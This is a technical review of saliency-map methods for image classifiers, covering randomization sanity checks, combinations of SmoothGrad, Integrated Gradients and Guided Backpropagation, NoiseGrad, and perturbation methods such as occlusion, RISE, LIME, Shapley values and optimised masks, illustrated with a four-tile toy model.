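*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the check in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that grain no longer counts as change. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that trained features do not pass through to the randomised layers. On ImageNet, the similarity scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, which is a worse result, while Guided Backpropagation's barely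 changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so grain had biased the original check but accounted for only a small part of the gap.

The other version drops the comparison of two maps. It measures how complex a map is before and after all the weights become random, and reports the relative increase:

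$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. A random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map should become more disordered and q should be positive. Across four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random attributions.

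This measure can miss changes in a map because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. In the tile example, the gradient maps 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 have the same entropy, so q is zero even though credit has correctly moved from tile a to tile c.

*HINT* (2022) suggests examining hidden layers instead of pixels. In its example, guided maps of a hidden layer concentrated more on a bird's beak and tail when fewer layers had random weights, so it argues that Guided Backpropagation could pass the randomization test. A single example is weak evidence, but the result fits the finding that the method depends on learned convolutional filters.

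Researchers still use the check in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image classifier's weights from the output downwards and compared its maps before and after. It used absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves and showed more similarity. The paper took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check can't support that conclusion, because a map of random noise would have had an even lower similarity.

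## Combining the three methods

Smilkov and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with the other two methods in the paper that introduced it. They noticed that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on objects against a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. They averaged Guided Backpropagation maps over noisy copies of the image, did the same with Integrated Gradients, and judged by eye that both kinds of map became more coherent. Captum, a widely used software library, offers this averaging as a function called Noise Tunnel, which *No Masks Needed* (2025) describes as a way to get more stable maps.

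Another way to combine methods is to keep the path from baseline to image but replace the gradient inside the integral. Nielsen, Epifano and colleagues proposed two such combinations in *Performance Evaluation of Combination Methods of Saliency Mapping Algorithms* and compared them with the two that average finished maps.

### Four formulas

Let $g_i(x)$ be the derivative of the class score F with respect to pixel i, and $G_i(x)$ the value that guided backpropagation gives for the same pixel. The baseline is x′, and $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ are images of random noise with standard deviation σ. Two combinations average finished maps.

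Smoothed Integrated Gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_i+\varepsilon_{j,i}-x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x'+\alpha(x+\varepsilon_j-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Smoothed Guided Backpropagation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}G_i(x+\varepsilon_j)$$

The other two replace the gradient inside the path integral.

Integrated SmoothGrad:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_i\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')+\varepsilon_j\big)\,d\alpha$$

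Integrated Guided Backpropagation:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 G_i\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Smoothed Integrated Gradients and Integrated SmoothGrad are closely related. Smoothed Integrated Gradients uses noise that grows from zero at the baseline to full strength at the image, while Integrated SmoothGrad uses full-strength noise along the whole path. Adding the same noise to the baseline as to the image would turn the first formula into the second, because the noise would cancel in the factor in front of the integral.

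### What the attributions add up to

By completeness, the Integrated Gradients attributions for one noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$ sum to $F(x + \varepsilon) - F(x')$. Smoothed Integrated Gradients averages these attributions over many noisy copies. If the baseline $x'$ is fixed, the averaged attributions sum to $F_\sigma(x) - F(x')$, where the smoothed score $F_\sigma(x)$ is the average score of the noisy copies.

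Integrated SmoothGrad averages the gradients first, and the average gradient is the gradient of the smoothed score $F_\sigma$. The method is therefore ordinary Integrated Gradients applied to $F_\sigma$, and its attributions add up to $F_\sigma(x) - F_\sigma(x')$. It also has the other axiomatic properties of Integrated Gradients, but for $F_\sigma$. Both results require signed values, so neither holds if the software takes absolute values before averaging.

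The difference matters when noise changes the score. Suppose the image in the four-tile model has only tile b hidden, the baseline has every tile shown, and the noise is 0.5 per tile. Without noise, the image scores 0.7 and the baseline scores 1, a difference of −0.3. Noise lowers these scores to 0.639 and 0.939. The attributions from Integrated SmoothGrad add up to 0.639 − 0.939 = −0.3, while those from Smoothed Integrated Gradients add up to 0.639 − 1 = −0.361. The extra −0.061 comes from comparing the image's smoothed score with the baseline's unsmoothed score.

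Integrated Guided Backpropagation has no such guarantee, because the guided values may not be the gradient of any function. The table uses the full four-tile image as the input, the image with all tiles hidden as the baseline, and noise of 0.2 for the methods that use noise. The true difference in score between the two images is 1.

| Method | a and b, each | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
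| Integrated Gradients | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.460 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Integrated SmoothGrad | 0.460 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Integrated Guided Backpropagation, cap written as 1 − ReLU(1 − z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Guided Backpropagation, cap written as z − ReLU(z − 1) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

If the guided rule blocks a signal at every point on the path, the path integral is also zero, so integrating does not recover the signal. Smoothed Guided Backpropagation gives the same tile values as the integrated version in both cases, because noise doesn't change which signals the rule blocks here.

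Adding noise to Integrated Gradients has almost no benefit in this model, because the path already accounts for saturation and the score has no small fluctuations to average out. A real network's score may also fluctuate in directions away from the path. Smoothing could help there, because Integrated Gradients samples the gradient along a single line and noise adds samples from around it.

The combinations also treat black pixels differently. With a black baseline, Integrated SmoothGrad gives a black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, as Integrated Gradients does. In Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the noise changes the pixel's value, so the pixel can get a nonzero attribution, but not necessarily a meaningful one. If tile a is hidden in both the image and the baseline and the other tiles are shown in the image, the expected attribution of tile a at noise of 0.2 is −0.0005. An average over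 15 copies has a standard error of 0.03, so almost all of the attribution it shows at tile a is due to chance.

### The cost of one map

Nielsen and colleagues used 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 50 path steps for Integrated Gradients. Separately, the two methods need 15 and 50 backward passes per map, but combining them takes 15 × 50 = 750. Combining Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad takes only 15 passes, and combining it with Integrated Gradients takes 50. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) used 50 copies for SmoothGrad and 200 steps for Integrated Gradients, running the methods separately. Combining them at those settings would take 10,000 passes per map.

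Integrated SmoothGrad can be estimated without the full grid. It averages over path positions and noise images together, so a program could draw one new noise image at each of 50 path points and estimate the same quantity in 50 passes. The estimate would be less precise than one from 750 passes, but the user could choose any number of passes. Nielsen and colleagues did not test this approach.

### The Rowan comparison

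Nielsen and colleagues compared nine methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet18 for the other two. They rated each method on visual coherence (how well the highlights stayed on the object) and edge differentiation (how clearly the object's edges stood out). The table converts their ratings, which ran from "very low" to "very high", to a scale of 1 to 5. Each cell lists the scores for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in that order.

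| Method | Backward passes | Coherence | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 5, 1, 2 | 5, 2, 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 15 | 3, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 2, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 750 | 4, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Smoothed Guided Backpropagation | 15 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
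| Integrated SmoothGrad | 750 | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Integrated Guided Backpropagation | 50 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2 |

Adding noise improved the look of the maps. It raised the total of the six ratings from 12 to 20 for Integrated Gradients and from 17 to 20 for Guided Backpropagation. Adding a path integral generally did not improve the maps, and it lowered the total from 20 to 16 for SmoothGrad and from 17 to 11 for Guided Backpropagation. No combination scored higher than SmoothGrad alone.

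For a quantitative test, they replaced pixels with the image mean in the order given by each map and plotted the average probability of the correct class. They used 500 MNIST images and 100 from each of the other two datasets, with a random map as the control. SmoothGrad, Smoothed Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Guided Backpropagation did best on average across the three datasets.

Nielsen and colleagues found minimal correlation between how the maps looked and how they performed on these curves. Integrated Guided Backpropagation is the clearest example, with the second-lowest visual total but one of the three best results on the curves. The researchers also concluded that combinations generally give better results, but their evidence doesn't support this. One of the three best methods was not a combination, and neither of the two combinations that needed 750 passes was in the top three.

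### Retraining on random gaps

A network trained on complete images may react to removed pixels because they look strange rather than because information is missing. Nielsen and colleagues therefore retrained their networks on images with 0% to 90% of the pixels removed. On MNIST, accuracy was still 95% with 70% of the pixels removed, but fell to 91% at 80% and 74% at 90%.

The Rowan study calls this procedure ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", but it removes training pixels at random. The original protocol removes the highlighted pixels from the training images, so a network can learn to use whatever evidence the map missed. The Rowan networks could not learn this way, so the experiment is better understood as a subtractive test on networks that tolerate scattered gaps. Its ranking provides little evidence of how the combinations would do in a real retraining test.

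One advantage of the change is that every method is tested on the same ten networks per dataset, so differences between methods cannot come from lucky or unlucky training runs. But the networks learned to handle isolated missing pixels, which they can infer from the neighbours. Removing a solid patch highlighted by a map removes the neighbours too, producing images unlike any in the training set. The score could therefore fall faster for such a map than for a scattered one, even if its ranking of pixels were no better. SmoothGrad may have benefited from this because its highlights are coherent.

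Both kinds of retraining also test a map on a different model from the one it should explain. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *EvalAttAI*. They propose instead repeatedly adding a scaled copy of the map to the image and measuring how fast accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. They recommend the plain gradient as the main method and advise against developing new operations to make maps more appealing. However, they did not test combinations, and their test favours the gradient because it is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the score most.

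### Later tests of smoothed path maps

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results for Smoothed Integrated Gradients in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*. They averaged Integrated Gradients over six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random images. One version weights the baselines equally, as Expected Gradients does. The other gives more weight to a baseline when removing fewer of the top pixels in its map halves the score. They then averaged the maps over eight noisy copies of the image, with 15% noise.

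| Method, averaged over seven networks | Subtractive test (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.080 | 0.482 |
| Equal weights | 0.058 | 0.407 |
| Equal weights, smoothed | 0.024 | 0.485 |
| Fitted weights | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Fitted weights, smoothed | 0.018 | 0.519 |

Smoothing more than halved the subtractive score with both fitted and equal weights. The equal-weight result is more reliable, because the fitted weights come from a pixel-removal procedure much like the test itself. With equal weights, most of the improvement in overlap compared with SmoothGrad disappeared, and on four of the seven networks the overlap was lower than SmoothGrad's.

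The smoothed version uses 48 path integrals, from eight noisy copies of the image and six baselines, while the unsmoothed version uses six, so the comparison does not show that the noise caused the improvement. Averaging over 48 baselines without adding noise to the image might have done as well, but Tran and colleagues did not report that control.

Another variant squares each noisy Integrated Gradients map before averaging, which removes the completeness guarantee. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that it has high faithfulness and stability. But Integrated Gradients alone and occlusion, which covers parts of the image, also did well on all the models in the same tests, so the extra averaging could improve on them only slightly.

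### Noise on the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, move the noise from the image to the network. They multiply every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, compute a map, and average over many such networks. If $M(x; W)$ is the map for weights W, then

$$\text{NoiseGrad}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}M(x;W_k), \qquad \text{FusionGrad}(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_j;W_k)$$

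FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because its noise pushes images across the boundary between classes, where gradients are steep. Adding noise to the weights moves the boundary instead of the image.

They set the weight noise so that accuracy loses about 5% of its lead over chance. For example, a ten-class network that is right 90% of the time is 80 points above chance, so the noise should lower its accuracy by 4 points, to 86%. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, includes both methods in its comparison and also limits the loss of accuracy to 5%.

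In the four-tile model with every tile shown, noise of 0.2 on the weights moves the sum just as noise of 0.2 on the tiles does, so the same 4% of copies fall below the cap. Tile a gets 0.017 instead of SmoothGrad's 0.024, because copies tend to fall below the cap when a's weight is low. Like SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad escapes saturation only if the noise is large enough.

Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so the background carried no information about the digit. They measured the share of a map's top-ranked pixels that fell in the square around the digit, the correlation between predicted and observed score changes when 32 random pixels turned black, and how much a map changed when the image changed slightly.

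| Base map | Noise | In the digit's square (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| | Image (SmoothGrad) | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| | Weights (NoiseGrad) | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| | Both (FusionGrad) | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
| Integrated Gradients | None | 0.640 | 0.343 | 0.056 |
| | Image | 0.668 | 0.351 | 0.059 |
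| | Weights | 0.688 | 0.359 | 0.017 |
| | Both | 0.698 | 0.354 | 0.018 |

Noise on the weights made the maps much more stable but raised the correlation by at most 0.03, while the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.15. For Integrated Gradients, noise on the image alone raised the correlation by less than 0.01 and left the maps slightly less stable. On ImageNet with plain gradients, the correlation rose from 0.021 to 0.033 with SmoothGrad and 0.041 with FusionGrad, both still close to zero.

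A NoiseGrad map is the gradient of the average score of many perturbed networks, so a feature that appears in it need not matter much to the original network. The map is therefore better suited to studying what similar networks rely on than to auditing one particular network. Bykov and colleagues found ten samples of each kind of noise sufficient for FusionGrad, which means 100 passes with plain gradients. Changing the weights also takes time, and with 100 samples on a graphics processor, NoiseGrad was about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for plain gradients and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients.

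### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies two maps. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose units form several feature maps, each a coarse grid recording where the network detected some pattern. The formula in the survey of Sarpong and Commey is

$$L_c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the k-th feature map and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all its positions. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The result is enlarged to the size of the image and multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the guided map. According to Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) in *Robust Explainability*, the purpose is to add pixel-level detail to Grad-CAM.

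Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat, and the guided map gives both outlines a value of 0.8. If the Grad-CAM map for "dog" is 0.9 over the dog and 0.1 over the cat, the product is 0.72 on the dog's outline and 0.08 on the cat's. The product depends on the chosen class even though the guided map hardly does, but the class information is only as fine as Grad-CAM's grid. Within the dog, the guided map determines which edges stand out, and those edges might look much the same for another class. The combination takes only about two backward passes, but it failed the randomization check of Adebayo and colleagues, and its values don't add up to a difference in score.

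### When a combination is worth its cost

The main alternative to a 750-pass map is an ordinary Integrated Gradients map averaged over 15 random baselines, because it needs the same number of passes. Kavak and Wachinger's results for averaged noise baselines make it a strong one. None of these experiments compares the two approaches at the same number of passes. Until one does, extra baselines are the safer choice for someone who wants to explain a difference in score, because the map's total still refers to the original score, not a smoothed one.

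Integrated SmoothGrad makes sense when the smoothed score is what matters, for example if the camera adds about as much noise as the smoothing does and the question is how the classifier behaves on such images. Smoothed Integrated Gradients has better test results but is harder to justify in principle, because it compares a smoothed score for the image with an unsmoothed score for the baseline. Anyone using it should at least check that $F_\sigma(x)$ is close to $F(x)$, which takes only one forward pass per noisy copy.

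If the only goal is a steadier map, reweighting the gradients may take less computation than adding noise. Myana and colleagues divide the score change at each path step among the pixels in proportion to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where a larger τ makes the shares more equal. Their method needs no more passes than Integrated Gradients. They report maps about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method on average, but a lead of only 0.44% on tests that depend on the ranking of pixels. Because an exponential is never zero, every pixel gets a share of each change. With their recommended τ of 3, the irrelevant tile d would get 0.235, almost as much as the 0.265 that tile a gets. The ranking is right and the total is still 1, but the individual values are misleading. A smaller τ would separate the tiles more clearly but would not reduce d's share to zero.

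The guided combinations take little computation. Smoothed Guided Backpropagation needs 15 passes and did well on both parts of the Rowan comparison, so it is a reasonable way to picture the patterns that reach the deeper layers. Averaging over more noisy copies of the image will not help it show why the network chose one class over another, because the method applies the same backward rule to every copy.

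## Methods that hide parts of the image, and how they differ from gradients

All the maps so far come from a backward pass through the network. Perturbation-based methods instead hide parts of the image, run the altered image through the classifier and record how the class score changes. Most of them need only the scores, so they also work on a classifier that a user can query without access to its internals.

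### Slopes and finite changes

For a pixel i and a region R, the two kinds of measurement are

$$\text{gradient}_i=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h},\qquad \text{drop}_R=f(x)-f(x_{R\to r})$$

where $e_i$ changes only pixel i, and $x_{R\to r}$ is the image with region R replaced by r. The gradient describes an infinitesimal change and involves no region or replacement. The drop is a finite change, and it depends on the size of the region and on the replacement value. Black, grey and a blur can give different drops for the same region, and an unnatural replacement can move the score by itself.

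In the four-tile model, fading tile a out of the full image lowers the sum from 1.3 to 0.7. The score stays at 1 until the tile is half faded, then falls to 0.7. The gradient at the full image is 0 because it measures only how the score changes as the fading begins, while hiding the tile measures the whole drop of 0.3.

Gradient methods use the network's internals for practical reasons. One could estimate the gradient from the network's scores alone by slightly changing one input value at a time, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 such runs. Methods that hide parts of the image keep the number of runs manageable by working with regions instead of pixels, which makes their maps coarser.

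### Occlusion

To test whether their network recognised the object in a photograph or its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability dropped sharply, and if the ball stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on a wheel. Their deconvnet pictures could not have revealed what the classification depended on, because they show only what activates a unit.

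Later versions usually plot the drop in score instead of the remaining probability. For an image W pixels wide, a square p pixels wide and a step of s pixels between positions, the method needs about ((W − p)/s + 1)² runs. Moving a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image takes 441 runs.

Hiding one tile at a time from the full four-tile image gives 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b, and 0 for c and d. Hiding c alone does not change the score because c adds only 0.1 to the sum, which exceeds the cap by 0.3. Integrated Gradients gives c 0.0769 because its path starts with all tiles hidden, and c raises the score until the sum reaches the cap. Tile c also matters if a is missing, since hiding c then lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.6, but hiding one tile at a time does not test that combination.

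The values for a and b are too low for the same reason. When one tile is hidden, the other still supplies part of the same evidence, so the four drops add up to only 0.6, although hiding everything lowers the score by 1. If the evidence is fully redundant, as in the two-input example of Shrikumar and colleagues, the map gives both inputs zero. The values are too high when the score needs both tiles together. If the score is a × b, hiding either tile lowers it by 1, so the drops add up to 2.

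A larger square can expose redundancy, but it assigns credit less precisely. Suppose the tiles are in a row and the square covers two at once. Hiding a and b lowers the score by 0.9, hiding b and c by 0.4, and hiding c and d by 0. If each tile gets the average drop over the squares that covered it, the map is 0.9, 0.65, 0.2 and 0. Tile c now gets 0.2, mostly because it is next to b.

The appendix of *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and selects 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That choice is based on how the map looks, but the right size for detecting an effect depends on how far the evidence extends, which the user does not know in advance.

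### Random masks

Testing every pair of regions would catch more redundancy, but 49 regions already make 1,176 pairs, and evidence can be spread over more than two. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at random instead. They define a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that leave it visible. With N masks, the estimate is

$$S_i\approx\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_k)\,m_{k,i}$$

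where $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask k keeps pixel i and 0 if it dims the pixel to zero, and p is the share of pixels kept on average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the reading as an average is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. The real masks have soft edges with values in between.

To make a mask, the program switches each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off with equal probability. It smoothly enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, then crops it to the image's size at a random offset. Coarse masks avoid the scattered pixel changes that can fool a network, and they reduce the number of samples needed. Petsiuk and colleagues still used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and acknowledged that some maps remained noisy. In one photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, which explained why ResNet-50 had given "cow" some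 probability.

Averaging over all 16 combinations of the four tiles gives 0.825 for a and b, 0.625 for c and 0.5875 for d. Tile d is irrelevant, but it still gets the average score of all the masked images, so only differences between pixels are informative in such a map. Subtracting the average score when a tile is hidden from the average when it is shown removes this offset and gives 0.475 for a and b, 0.075 for c and 0 for d.

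### A linear model over segments

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hides random combinations, but it fits a linear model to the resulting scores. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For each sample it greys out a random set of them and runs the classifier. It then chooses the weights w that minimise

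$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\big(f(z_k)-w_0-w\cdot z_k\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z_k$ lists which superpixels are visible, $w_0$ is a constant, and $D$ is the distance between the altered image and the original, so images close to the original count more. To keep the explanation short, LIME uses Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, to pick the K most useful superpixels, then refits the weights for those alone.

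The width σ determines what the map measures. If all 16 tile combinations count equally, the fitted weights are 0.475, 0.475, 0.075 and 0, the same as the differences in averages above. If each additional hidden tile divides a sample's weight by nine, the fitted weights become 0.339, 0.339, 0.019 and 0. As σ shrinks further, they approach the single-tile drops of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, which again don't show the redundant evidence.

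A straight line also cannot level off at the cap, so the equally weighted fit predicts 1.1 for the full image, which scores 1. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring such errors on the samples and reporting them with the explanation. A LIME map without that figure is hard to trust. They also point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible superpixels explains the decision. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about 10 minutes.

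### Shapley values over segments

The Shapley value's average over all orders works for segments as well as for single pixels. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values to LIME. They showed that a set of desirable properties leaves only one solution among additive explanations, and a linear regression with the right weights finds it. For M segments, a combination with s of them visible gets the weight

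$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four tiles, each combination with one or three visible tiles gets a weight of 0.25, and each combination with two gets 0.125. When no tiles or all four are visible, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the line must match the scores for those two cases exactly. As a result, the values (0.467, 0.467, 0.067 and 0) add up to 1, while LIME's add up to 1.025.

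An exact calculation needs all $2^M$ combinations. A typical vision transformer, a network that processes an image as separate patches, uses 196 patches according to *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which gives about $10^{59}$ combinations. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) gets exact values by merging a transformer's 144 patches into 9 or 16 larger ones, which takes 512 or 65,536 runs. It hides a patch by replacing the patch's usual numerical code with an empty token. This avoids choosing a colour, but the token is still a replacement value. The usual alternative to an exact calculation is sampling, and *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) samples the combinations with the highest weights first.

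### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. In their deletion game, the aim is to hide as little as possible while lowering the score as much as possible. The mask m is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where it is fully hidden, and the search minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i(1-m_i)+\lambda_2\,\text{roughness}(m)+f(x\text{ masked by }m)$$

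The aim of the preservation game is to keep as little of the image as possible while maintaining the score. The standard settings use a 28-by-28 mask, enlarged eight times, to blur the image. The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so the method reports a finite change but needs gradients to find it.

Without the roughness penalty, the search tends to produce masks that exploit quirks of the network. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi also shift the image randomly by a few pixels during the search, so that a mask cannot succeed by relying on exact pixel positions. A learned mask is easy to check by blurring the region it highlights. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box over the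 bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it considerably.

The penalties can change the explanation completely. With a penalty of 0.2 per hidden tile, the best mask hides a and b, which gives a total of 0.5 (0.4 in penalties plus a remaining score of 0.1). At a penalty of 0.05 the best mask also hides c, and at 0.5 it hides nothing. The result also depends on where the search starts. A search that starts from the full image gets stuck there, because the gradient is zero and the penalty discourages hiding. With a penalty of 0.2, a search that starts with everything hidden reveals c and d and correctly leaves a and b hidden. Fong and Vedaldi start by hiding a central disc just large enough to suppress the score almost completely, which also avoids the flat region.

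Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a particular balance between them means. They instead fix the area at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image in turn, and for each area they search for 1,600 steps to find the smooth mask whose visible part gives the highest logit. The explanation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score, by default the original image's score.

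In the four-tile model, a mask that keeps a quarter of the image can keep either a or b. Both choices score 0.6, so the mask makes one of two equal tiles look irrelevant. A mask that keeps half the image can keep both tiles and restore the score of 1. A fixed area is easier to interpret than a penalty. But someone still has to choose the smoothing, the strength of the blur and the target score, so the claim by Fong and colleagues that they removed all tunable settings from the search is too strong. In one example, keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph. The blurred part may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur may have raised the logit, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

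### The methods side by side

| Method | Runs in published settings | Gradients needed | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | No | Size, step and colour of the square |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | No | Grid, share kept, number of masks |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 | No | Segments, samples, σ, K, colour |
| Exact Shapley values | 512 for 9 segments, 65,536 for 16 | No | Segments, replacement value |
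| Optimised mask | 300, forward and backward | Yes | Penalties, blur, start, number of steps |
| Extremal perturbation | 9,600, forward and backward | Yes | Areas, smoothing, blur, target score |

For the full four-tile image, with hidden tiles as the zero point, the results are:

| Method | a and b, each | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one tile at a time | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
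| Integrated Gradients | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0 |
| LIME, all combinations equal | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.588 |
| Optimised mask, cost 0.2 | hidden | kept | kept |

Integrated Gradients is closer to Shapley values and LIME than to the gradient, even though it is built from gradients. The methods differ mainly in which changes to the image each one considers.

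### Where the two families meet

By completeness, Integrated Gradients measures a finite change in the score. If the baseline is the same image with only region R replaced, the attributions are zero outside R and add up to the drop in score from hiding R, so occlusion is a special case. Fong and Vedaldi show that the gradient is also linked to masks. If a mask multiplies the image, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask is gradient times input at the point where nothing is hidden.

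Agarwal and colleagues prove the closest link between these methods and gradients, which connects SmoothGrad to C-LIME, their variant of LIME. Unlike LIME, C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to every input value instead of switching segments off, weights all samples equally because most already lie near the original, and fits a plain linear model by least squares without selecting features. When the noise is independent across inputs, each weight in the linear model approaches the covariance between its input value and the classifier's output, divided by the noise variance, as the number of samples grows. By Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, this ratio equals the average gradient, which SmoothGrad estimates. With the same noise and enough samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore converge to the same map, although C-LIME never computes a gradient.

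With noise of 0.2, both methods score tile a at 0.024, while LIME scores it at 0.475 when whole tiles are hidden. The gap comes from how much each method changes the tiles, not from the use of gradients. The theorem does not cover ordinary LIME, which greys out superpixels, so it cannot explain any agreement between that method's map and SmoothGrad's.

C-LIME also needs far more computation than SmoothGrad. A least-squares fit has a unique answer only if there are more samples than inputs, so C-LIME would need at least 150,529 runs for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. SmoothGrad can use its usual 50 copies because each backward pass gives a derivative for every pixel. Agarwal and colleagues found that the two methods agreed after about 100 samples, but their datasets had only 2, 11 and 15 inputs.

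### Sensitivity to the settings

In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much a map changes when a user changes one setting. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared each new map with a reference map by SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: square of 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion: square of 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
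| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Optimised mask: random starting mask | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies to between 100 and 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The LIME result is the most worrying, because changing the random seed is no reason for the explanation to change. More samples would reduce the variation but take more computation. SmoothGrad's row shows that gradient methods have the same weakness.

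Occlusion maps can change greatly with the size of the square used to hide parts of the image. When a tennis ball on a black background was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained visible for the classifier to recognize it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. Even making a 53-pixel square one pixel smaller or larger had a large effect on how well the map located objects. For ResNet-50, the localization error averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across the three sizes.

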